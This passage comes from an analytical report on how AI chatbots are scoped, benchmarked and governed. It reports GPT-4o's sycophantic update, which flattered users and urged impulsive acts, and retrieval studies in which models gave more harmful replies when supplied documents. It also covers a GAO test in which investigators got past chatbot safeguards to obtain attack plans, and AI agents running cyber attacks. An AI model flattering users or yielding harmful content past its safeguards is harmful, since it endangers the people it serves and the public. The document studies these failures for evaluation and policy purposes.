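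In February 2026, MLCommons announced a programme to turn results into a simple risk label for buyers and to adapt the tests to particular regions and industries (MLCommons, 2026). The label will help buyers compare only products whose makers agree to take part. MLCommons lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that were eligible for the Chinese test but whose makers had forbidden benchmarking or asked it to leave out their results.

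### A shared test with separate pass marks

IMDA rejects a single baseline for all applications, yet its Starter Kit lists AILuminate as a core benchmark. These positions are consistent because IMDA recommends using the same test questions but lets each organisation set its own pass mark. It also requires a public benchmark to be well designed and representative of the application's setting. IMDA recommends AILuminate for content that is harmful or illegal in a "Western context", and is developing separate tests for Singapore and for South-East Asia.

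IMDA names no core benchmark for two of its five common risks, biased decisions and data leakage. Both vary with the application, since which decisions count as biased depends on what should influence them, and an application can leak only the data it has access to. AILuminate doesn't cover bias either, so using its list wouldn't prompt a reluctant recruitment company to check whether its chatbot favours men. IMDA's support for AILuminate is also less independent than it looks, because IMDA owns the AI Verify Foundation.

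The housing-benefit office could use the self-harm prompts and require the chatbot to pass all of them. The prompts on specialised advice would be much less useful. Under AILuminate's rules, a reply with legal, medical or financial advice passes if it contains a disclaimer anywhere, and the evaluator does not check whether the advice is correct. A chatbot that gave a claimant a deadline a week too late and added "please consult an adviser" would pass. The dieting advice in the anorexia case would probably pass too, since it ended by recommending professional help.

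### When a model gets documents to read

Most teams will never run AILuminate on their own product. They will see a grade for the underlying model and hope it still applies, which MLCommons does not promise. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a developer who adds a new system prompt to a tested system must present the resulting system as untested. Almost every application has its own system prompt, so under that rule almost none can claim the underlying model's grade.

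The best evidence on whether this caution is justified comes from tests of retrieval. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first alone and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the replies. Eight of the models were markedly less safe with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of harm categories in which it showed weaknesses rose from seven to all 16.

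Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained harmful material from Wikipedia, which would be the obvious explanation. The middle column of results below excludes those sets.

| Model | Unsafe replies, no documents | With harmless documents | With harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
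| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

An and colleagues read a sample of the replies and found two patterns. Sometimes a model used harmless facts in a harmful way, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on escaping a pursuit. Sometimes it added dangerous information that was not in the documents and that it would have withheld without them. They suspect that requests to summarise sources don't resemble the requests developers train models to refuse.

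An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it, because the ranking stayed mostly the same. The three worst models did keep their places, but the ranking is a poor guide to choosing among the top three. Without documents, each of them fails about three times in 1,000 hostile attempts, so a team would have no reason to prefer any of them based on that result. With harmless documents, two of them fail about 78 and 79 times, and the third about seven.

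An and colleagues changed the instructions along with the documents, so part of the rise may come from the new wording, although the models tended to get worse with more documents. Their models are also old. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes more carefully with five newer open models and 346 harmful questions. Each model answered with no documents, with documents that contained the harmful answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't contain it, and with documents on unrelated safe subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions to which the model gave the correct harmful answer.

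| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic only | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

A correct answer isn't always a harmful one, so three safety classifiers also voted on each reply. By their votes, documents on the same topic left Gemma, Llama and Ministral about as safe as before or safer, but made Phi slightly less safe and Qwen clearly less safe. Qwen fell from third safest of the five without documents to least safe with relevant ones. Unrelated documents made every model safer, though perhaps only because the model couldn't find an answer in them.

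These results narrow An and colleagues' claim about harmless documents but don't refute it. The two studies also tested different kinds of request. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out specialised advice and requests to write harmful content, while one of An and colleagues' examples of the problem is a misleading speech about climate change. A team can't predict from either study how its own model will behave, but it can learn which questions to worry about. The housing-benefit office's guidance is unrelated to a question about explosives, but a page on how the office checks claims is relevant to a question about hiding a partner's income, so the office should test the chatbot with questions like that.

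General results can also be too pessimistic. An and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts that worked on a plain model failed once the model had documents to read.

### Fine-tuning, system prompts and filters

There is less evidence on fine-tuning and system prompts. Goh and colleagues cite experiments on both, and An and colleagues tested Zephyr, which its makers built by fine-tuning a Mistral model and removing its safety training. Without documents, Zephyr gave unsafe replies to 38.5% of questions, compared with 8.7% and 20.5% for two releases of Mistral's own chat model. But these models differ in several ways, and few companies set out to remove safety training, so the gap is weak evidence of what would happen if the office trained a model on old case letters.

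Changes outside the model can also make a system safer. In AILuminate's English results, two Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their output. A team that rejected either model because of its Fair grade without the filter would have ruled out a system with the same grade as GPT-4o.

Rankings can change even when the system stays the same. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared ten models' effects on users, such as whether a model supports their learning, in 48,540 simulated conversations. The order of the models changed with the user's age and with the weight given to each measure. This suggests, as do Kempermann and colleagues' results on vulnerable users, that a single grade averages over people for whom different models are best.

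### Whether general guardrails carry over

A ready-made guardrail may not protect a team that can't rely on the model's grade. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this at the financial data company Bloomberg in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*. They listed content risks specific to financial services, collected examples through red-teaming, and ran open-source guardrails on them. The guardrails missed most of the risks. This doesn't show that they fail at their intended task, since a filter built to catch violence and hate isn't designed to flag a polite message that reveals a company's unannounced profits. But a bank can't rely on such a filter alone. An and colleagues' study also came out of Bloomberg and shares an author with this one, so the two are not entirely independent evidence.

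A guardrail given the team's own policy should do better. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani tested three such guardrails for Mozilla.ai on 30 questions about seeking asylum, each in English and Farsi. Three language models answered all 60 versions, and the guardrails scored every answer twice, once against a policy in English and once against the same policy in Farsi. The policy's language should not have affected the scores.

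A guardrail called Glider changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 22 to 32 of the 60 answers, depending on which model had written them. A guardrail based on GPT-5-nano reversed its verdict on 6 to 13. FlowJudge changed its score for two at most, but mainly because it approved nearly everything. It gave one model's Farsi answers an average of about 4.7 out of 5, while a human rater gave them 3.6. The guardrails also endorsed factual claims they could not check. The models gave inconsistent answers of around 15 and 30 days when asked how long an asylum seeker in Milan has to appeal, and FlowJudge still described an answer as factual and fully compliant.

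The experiment was small, with one author as the only human rater and two of the guardrails run only once, so some of the differences may be chance. But one of its examples does not depend on those differences. Telling a traveller in trouble to contact their embassy is good advice that no general safety policy would prohibit. For someone who has fled their government, it could lead to arrest or deportation. A team has to know that its users include such people before it can write a rule against giving them this advice. It then has to test whether the guardrail applies the rule in every language those users speak, because Pakzad and Nissani's guardrails applied even a detailed policy unevenly.

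### What is left of the baseline

Supporters of a common baseline can accept that general results carry over imperfectly. They would say that a team should then add local tests, but has no reason to drop the shared ones. MLCommons takes nearly this position in its letter, writing that a safety claim must be "scoped" to a defined setting and set of permitted actions.

In An and colleagues' tests, the models that did worst without documents also did worst with them, so a very bad general score is a good reason to reject a model. A good score is much weaker evidence. MLCommons acknowledges this in its French results, which describe the tests as having only "negative predictive power". A team can therefore use published grades to drop the weakest models from its shortlist, then use its own tests to choose between the rest. It should also run the shared test on the finished application, as GovTech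 did with its own prompts in its pilot, because a filter can make a mediocre model safe enough to use and a set of documents can make a good model less safe.

The reply is less convincing about how people behave. A manager who sees "Very Good" on a label may put off the local tests that were supposed to follow, and the baseline would then replace them. MLCommons designs the label for non-specialists, who are the least likely to know that a new system prompt invalidates the result.

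Two studies could settle most of this. The first would build 20 models into 30 real applications, adding the system prompt, documents, fine-tuning and filters one at a time. Raters who knew each application's users would judge the replies, and researchers would check how well each model's general score predicted serious failures. If the models' ranking almost always held, teams could choose a model by its grade. If models with the same grade often differed tenfold, as they did with retrieval, the grade would be useful only for ruling models out.

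The second study would test whether the order of work matters. Researchers would ask teams to build the same product with the same budget, and randomly assign them to start from a shared list or from their own scope. Independent experts would then count the serious risks each team missed, including any that emerged in the first months of use. Researchers should tell half the teams in each group at the start that their model had an excellent general grade. If those teams tested less and missed more risks, the baseline would be doing harm that improving its prompts could not fix.

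## The case for learning from real use, and how much misuse can be foreseen

The housing-benefit office wrote its limits and tests before any claimant had used the chatbot. Supporters of the learn-from-use view think it wrote most of them too early. They argue that people can't state good criteria until they have read real outputs, and that users will do things no one would have predicted from interviews. The office would therefore learn more from a month with a few hundred users, with someone reading every conversation, than from another month of planning. A shared list wouldn't be a substitute, because whoever wrote it had never seen this chatbot or its users.

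### Criteria that change as people read

The best evidence about criteria comes from a small experiment in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), in which nine people who use language models in their work wrote tests for a simple task. GPT-3.5 Turbo was instructed to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence, but not to extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of automatic checks with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and then picks the checks that agree best with those grades.

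Six participants began by asking the tool for criteria, and a seventh did so after writing one themselves. The other two graded between five and ten outputs first. Whichever way they started, participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some added a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. Others reinterpreted one they already had. Two people at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns.

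Hashtags caused the most confusion. One participant wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another would accept "Nike" without the hash sign. The tool gave both the same check, a search for the "#" character, which suited only the second. A participant who had started with criteria said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs. This is believable, but the study probably overstates how much criteria drift in practice. The participants were working on somebody else's task and had little reason to have considered hashtags before. A housing officer who has spent years correcting letters would start with firmer criteria.

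Drift can also make a test worse. Adding a criterion for a newly noticed fault improves the test, but changing "all" to "most" because the model keeps failing the stricter version may only make the test easier to pass. This is why IMDA wants teams to set pass marks in advance. Some criteria also don't need to drift. One participant distinguished acceptable failures from criteria that the output "must absolutely pass". The office, for example, can write down its hard limit on dangerous replies before seeing any outputs.

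### Reading failures before writing tests

Many engineers now read outputs before they write tests, a practice they call error analysis. They sample real conversations, note what is wrong with each bad answer, group the notes, and write automatic tests for the groups that matter. The Government Digital Service improved GOV.UK Chat through similar close reading.

Suppose the housing-benefit office reads 300 conversations from a trial and finds 45 bad answers. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the rules for pensioners to people of working age. The office had planned tests for abuse, late deadlines and leaks, and none would have caught this. But a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including a fault that affects 0.1% of conversations. After a full launch, that fault would affect 100 people a month.

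### OpenAI's argument for gradual deployment

OpenAI applies the same reasoning to whole products. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks, to arrive in one jump, but now expects a series of steps. If that is right, a developer can release each system, learn from how people use it and make the next one safer, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

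A more recent case gives the argument its strongest support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, before the public had used the model, it failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

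According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's *How we think about safety and alignment* subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He objects to this burden of proof. Two companies could both release a product in stages, with one expanding only after good results and the other expanding unless something went badly wrong. They would make the same decision when the evidence was clear but opposite decisions when it was thin, as it usually is early in a release.

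### What OpenAI had learned by 2022

Brundage was also the first author of OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which is one of the best accounts of misuse that a developer failed to predict. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020. It expected misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its programming model, and built its guidelines and detection around those risks. It then caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, both of which had featured less prominently in the early risk assessment.

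OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot with a few customers showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

The account also supports scoping. OpenAI analysed risks before each release, began with small private trials and capped how much each customer could use. OpenAI admits that it was slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It also admits that it filtered GPT-3's training data less strictly than it might have, because it first saw the model as an internal research project rather than a product. A team could have avoided this scoping mistake by asking who might eventually use the model.

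### What the later threat reports add

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish regular reports on the misuse they detect. The kinds of harm are mostly familiar, but their forms have kept changing.

| Harm | What OpenAI expected early on | What later reports describe |
|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation | Long misleading articles | Short comments and images, networks of fake news sites, and copy for state broadcasters |
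| Malicious software | A model that writes it on request | Harmless-looking pieces of code that criminals assemble elsewhere, then agents that run much of an attack |
| Fraud and spam | A less prominent risk | Romance scams, fake job applicants and fake dating apps |

The details of misuse are hard to guess, as with the fake job applicants described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). These people, possibly linked to North Korea, used ChatGPT to write CVs, invent referees and answer interview questions. Once hired, they used it to do the work and to make up excuses for avoiding video calls. A team could have listed "fraud" in its scope without thinking of this scheme, and most of the individual requests, such as help with a cover letter, would have looked normal.

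OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes the same difficulty in other cases. The company says it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, which were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. It found no evidence that its models had given the hackers in the report new abilities, and the models refused openly malicious requests. But a meaningful share of the activity involved "gray zone" requests, such as translating text or changing code, which could be innocent or malicious depending on context. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across an account instead of judging each message alone.

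Less than a year later, that picture was out of date for cyber attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes. People chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Separately, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how they organised the AI's work rather than by their technical skill, and it updated its detection to match. A threat profile that ranked attackers by skill, as the older methods do, would have been misleading within about a year.

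Influence operations have been less effective than people in 2022 feared, at least in the cases OpenAI has caught. Most of the posts OpenAI traced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) got little or no visible engagement. The elaborate Russian campaign described in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also seems to have reached a small audience. But Anthropic found that some people were using its Claude models to write material for Russian state media, which already have an audience.

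These reports are good evidence of what kinds of misuse exist, but poor evidence of how common each is. Companies find what their detectors look for and choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic states that its cases are not typical. Misusers also combine several models with ordinary websites and social media accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so each company may see only part of an operation.

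### Uses that nobody planned for

Some unexpected uses are harmless or even helpful. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. At that ratio, a filter that blocked every conversation about scams would turn away three possible victims for each scammer. The housing-benefit office should expect claimants to paste in a suspicious text message and ask whether it is real. A filter tuned to detect fraudulent messages would block those claimants, and the office is more likely to discover this by reading a week of logs than in a planning meeting.

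Other unplanned uses carry more risk. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports on two general chatbots that the US Department of Veterans Affairs gives its staff. Neither was specifically a clinical tool, but clinicians used them for patients' records. The inspector general found that the department had not classed the chatbots as high-impact. The clinical use was easy to predict, because the department employs many clinicians, who write a lot of notes. The department could have caught the problem by scoping properly at the start or by checking later how staff were using the chatbots.

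### The sycophancy episode

OpenAI failed to foresee the effects of an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, which it released on April 25, 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Some expert testers had thought the new version seemed "slightly off", but OpenAI's planned tests did not cover sycophancy, so there was no pass mark for it.

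Supporters of learning from use can point out that three days of real conversations revealed what the tests had missed, but OpenAI had not kept the release small. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Releasing the update to 1% of them first would have reached at most 5 million people in a week, still more than enough to notice a change in tone.

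Supporters of scoping can reply that researchers had already published studies of sycophancy in language models. Anyone who profiled a user in a mental health crisis might also have asked what would happen if the chatbot agreed with everything that person said. OpenAI could have foreseen the harm in this sense, but it hadn't built a test for sycophancy that could stop a release.

### Harms that developers foresaw and did not prevent

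Foreseeing a misuse doesn't prevent it if the safeguards fail. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that all four produced feasible information for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Two gave information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two for an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

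Developers had evidently anticipated the subject, because the investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform. The investigators got past those safeguards with common techniques. One platform locked their account, but only after it had supplied the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that GAO tested each platform only once. Four successes are still informative. If every platform had the same chance p of failing such a test, all four would fail with probability p⁴, which is below 5% unless p is at least 47%. So a similar investigator would probably succeed about half the time or more, although the companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards.

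The companies also objected that GAO had not checked whether a search engine would have supplied the same material, which is a fair objection about marginal risk. GAO accepts that the information was not new, but sees the danger in the platforms turning it into a plan in hours instead of weeks or months. To measure that difference, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators working without AI. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen have already used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada.

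Foresight fell short here because the developer of a general assistant can't exclude chemistry and electricity. It has to block every harmful way of asking about them, while an attacker needs only one that works. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) had already warned that no current system was immune to misuse and that safeguards needed continuous development. The results don't favour learning from use either, because ChatGPT had been public for more than three years by then and that experience had not fixed the problem.

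### Who pays for the lesson

The main objection to learning by release is that users bear the cost. By the rule of three, the office needs about 3/p conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a share p of them. On average, those conversations will contain

(3/p) × p = 3

failures, however rare the failure is. Rarity makes the lesson slower to learn but no cheaper.

The calculation assumes that staff recognise every failure. If they recognise only one in ten, the office needs ten times as many conversations and should expect 30 failures among them. Even if it stops at the first failure it recognises, about ten will have happened by then on average. Ten clumsy answers about opening hours would do little damage, but ten late deadlines could lead several families to lose their homes.

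Staff will also miss failures if they don't know what to look for. In its first account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. People often like flattery, so a team that judges a chatbot by its approval ratings could mistake a sycophantic update for an improvement. Similarly, a claimant who asks the office's chatbot about a deadline and gets a clear, confident answer with the wrong date may well click "helpful", and the harm will appear weeks later in a court file that nobody connects with the chatbot. To find such cases, the office has to decide in advance to compare missed deadlines with its conversation logs.

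The harm can be serious even when a company reacts quickly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) examines the sycophancy episode and its consequences. A newspaper article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling" prompted the brief. Harm to users has since led to lawsuits.

### A provisional scope with triggers

The evidence is fairly consistent that developers predicted most of the broad kinds of harm but often misjudged their form, their frequency and how well the safeguards would work. A team can therefore combine the two views by writing its hard limits and main threat profiles before release and leaving the finer criteria until it has read some outputs.

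The housing-benefit office can learn a lot before any claimant depends on the chatbot. It could run the chatbot on questions that claimants send to its staff and compare the chatbot's answers with the staff's. Claimants would see only the staff's answers, so a bad answer from the chatbot would not reach them, but the office would still have to protect their personal details. Next, debt advisers could try the chatbot with invented cases. The office would open it to the public only after both steps, for 2,000 conversations, and staff would read every one.

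Before the trial, the office should write down which findings would make it pause or revise the scope. Otherwise it will have to decide under pressure, when the launch date is close and each problem looks like an exception.

| Finding in the 2,000 conversations | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One deadline given too late | The chatbot probably exceeds the limit | Show only the official page for deadlines until staff find the cause |
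| One dangerous reply to someone in distress | It breaks a hard limit | Suspend the chatbot, fix the fault and retest with new prompts |
| Ten false refusals | The limit implies about four | Adjust the filter |
| Twenty conversations on a subject missing from the scope | This would mean 1,000 a month after launch | Write a user profile and tests for it |
| Housing officers use the chatbot to draft decisions | The purpose has changed | Repeat the risk assessment |
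| Two reviewers disagree about whether an answer is bad | The criterion is unclear | Rewrite it and mark the earlier answers again |

A single late deadline is enough because the office's limit is strict. About 100 of the 2,000 conversations would involve deadlines. If the chatbot gave late dates at the permitted rate of 0.02%, the chance of seeing even one in those 100 conversations would be 2%.

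The office should also record every change to a criterion and the answer that prompted it. A reviewer can then see whether staff have made the criteria more precise or gradually relaxed them to suit the chatbot. If the trial goes well, the office can move to 10,000 conversations a month, read a sample of them, and set new triggers for the larger number.

### What a team should not learn by experience

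A team can learn from a failure in real use only after it has happened, so it should rule out this approach for any harm that would be unacceptable even once, however small the release. Such harms include help with weapons that could kill many people, sexual images of children, and encouragement of suicide. They also include some that look minor in a log. If the chatbot told a violent man where his former partner now lives, she would have to move even if the office corrected the fault within an hour.

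For these harms, the office has to rely on substitutes, such as its red team's search for an invented claimant's address. Staff can also study near misses, such as a dangerous draft that the output filter blocked, and ask what would have happened if the filter had missed it. The developers' threat reports also help, because they describe real attacks on other systems that the office can try on its own chatbot before giving it access to any records.

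## Who may decide what risk is acceptable

The housing-benefit office has set every limit itself, including the limit of one late deadline a month, an error that could cause a claimant to lose their home. No claimant had a say in that figure. Some people think the choice belongs to the office, while others think claimants, or a regulator acting for them, should have a say.

### The organisation that runs the product

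NIST's guidance and IMDA's Starter Kit leave most of the decision to the organisation, mainly because it knows the product. The office knows who uses its chatbot and which mistakes staff can put right, and it can tighten a limit the day after it finds a problem. A regulator could hardly write separate limits for late deadlines, wrong carbon figures and every other mistake a chatbot can make. The organisation is also liable if something goes wrong, so it has a reason to be careful.

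The argument about liability is weaker when the organisation never has to pay for most of the harm. Suppose the chatbot saves the office £40,000 a year, but 12 claimants a year lose £5,000 each, £60,000 in total, because it told them a deadline that was too late. If only two of them trace the loss to the chatbot and win compensation, the office pays £10,000 and is still £30,000 better off. A manager who looks only at the office's accounts would keep the chatbot, although claimants lose more than the office saves.

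*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes a similar argument about the most advanced models, whose misuse could hurt people who never chose to use them. The developer gains from a release while outsiders bear much of the risk, so the paper argues that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much risk is too much. Until regulators do so, it argues that companies should set limits themselves.

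Regulators also lack some of the information they need. A developer knows what its model can do and how people use it, while a government may know more about likely attackers and weak points in society's defences. Neither can estimate the risk well without the other's information. Koessler and colleagues add that a regulator would need a lot of expertise to check a company's estimates, and might have to make its own.

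### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could say on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the Reuters story, carried by Global News, the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The document ran to more than 200 pages, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025), so Meta had written down its risk tolerance in far more detail than most companies.

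Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Goh and colleagues recommend much the same mix of departments for checking a list of risks. Such a review can catch problems that a single department would miss, but everyone who reviewed Meta's rules worked for the company, and nobody represented children or their parents.

After Reuters asked about the document, Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. According to the *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* from Senator Markey's office, the company called the material an error. The senator objected that Meta had used the guidelines internally and changed them only after Reuters exposed them. The Decoder reports that Meta later stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers.

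The document shows what Meta permitted its chatbots to do but not how often they did it, and a senator's anger and bad press don't establish what the public thinks. Even so, Meta dropped the passages on children within weeks of first being asked about them, so it evidently didn't think it could defend them as a reasonable view of acceptable risk.

Other companies could conclude from this that they should avoid writing down what risks they tolerate, so that nothing can leak. That would be unhelpful. Without written rules, a chatbot's limits depend on whatever its training and filters happen to allow, and outsiders have nothing specific to object to.

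### What European law leaves open

The EU's AI Act will remove that option for some teams. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk system must document how it manages risk and test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set in advance. An office that hired a contractor to build a chatbot and ran it under the office's own name would count as the provider.

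Two of the Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, correspond closely to parts of a scope. The "intended purpose" is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and advertising, so a company that advertises its chatbot as a therapist can't rely only on a manual that calls it entertainment. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs used general chatbots for patients' records, which would be a good example if the Act applied there.

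Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of its intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, then reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes that judgment or set a numerical limit. In practice the provider will judge first, and the authorities may later disagree.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called the approach in the Commission's first draft unworkable. They wanted the law to consider reasonableness and cost and to involve more stakeholders, and they wanted regulators to give guidance. A later article, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, links "acceptable" to Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle.

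Article 9 does not fully match ALARP. It requires providers to design out risks as far as is "technically feasible", whereas ALARP lets a company stop once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Article 9 could therefore require a feasible but ruinously expensive fix that ALARP would not. Another clause narrows the gap by limiting the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information.

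The duties in Article 9 don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. If the housing-benefit office were in the EU, a chatbot that only explained published rules would probably not count as high-risk. One that helped decide who receives benefit probably would, so the office should watch for staff who start using the chatbot to draft decisions.

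A narrower rule took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if the system exists for that purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. The regulation's preamble suggests training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting its use and acting on reports of abuse.

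The law gives a rough idea of how skilled an attacker a team should plan for, at least for these images. The provider has to consider someone who gets round the safeguards by rewording a prompt, but probably not someone who retrains the model. The law is less definite about how well the safeguards must work. Under the preamble, safeguards are acceptable if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, so somebody still has to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

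### American states and OpenAI

American states have approached the question through product rules and lawsuits. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring operators of companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. Neither law specifies how many messages expressing such thoughts a chatbot may miss, so the operator still chooses a failure rate, within what a court would consider reasonable.

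Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued. Their eight suits are separate but share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so they don't amount to eight independent judgements (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California sued in November (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

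The eight suits rely on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The core allegation, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. The states say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. They also say these harms were foreseeable, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

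In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Fortune notes that all of the allegations may date from before OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, but the states doubt that the current product is any safer.

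The remark that no system can be perfect is true, but a company could make it whether its safety record was very good or very bad. If OpenAI had published how many dangerous replies it was prepared to accept, a court could compare that figure with what happened. The states could also use the figure as damaging evidence, which is the problem Meta's document created.

Lawsuits are a slow way to settle what risk is acceptable. States sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young people on its social media platforms, and the company agreed to stronger child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement in August 2026. Deception claims also depend partly on whether a company told the truth about its product. A company that disclosed a high failure rate might defeat such a claim without making anyone safer.

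### Limits on abilities and limits on risk

A written limit is easier to enforce if it specifies exactly what to measure. Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of threshold, their word for any preset value above which a developer has to take more precautions. The last column of this table lists the main weakness of each.

| Threshold | What it limits | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
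| Compute | The amount of calculation used to train a model | The AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations | A rough guide to what the model can do |
| Capability | What the model can do | The model can help someone acquire a biological weapon | Leaves out how likely anyone is to try |
| Risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | The model adds no more than a set amount to losses from cybercrime | Estimates are unreliable |

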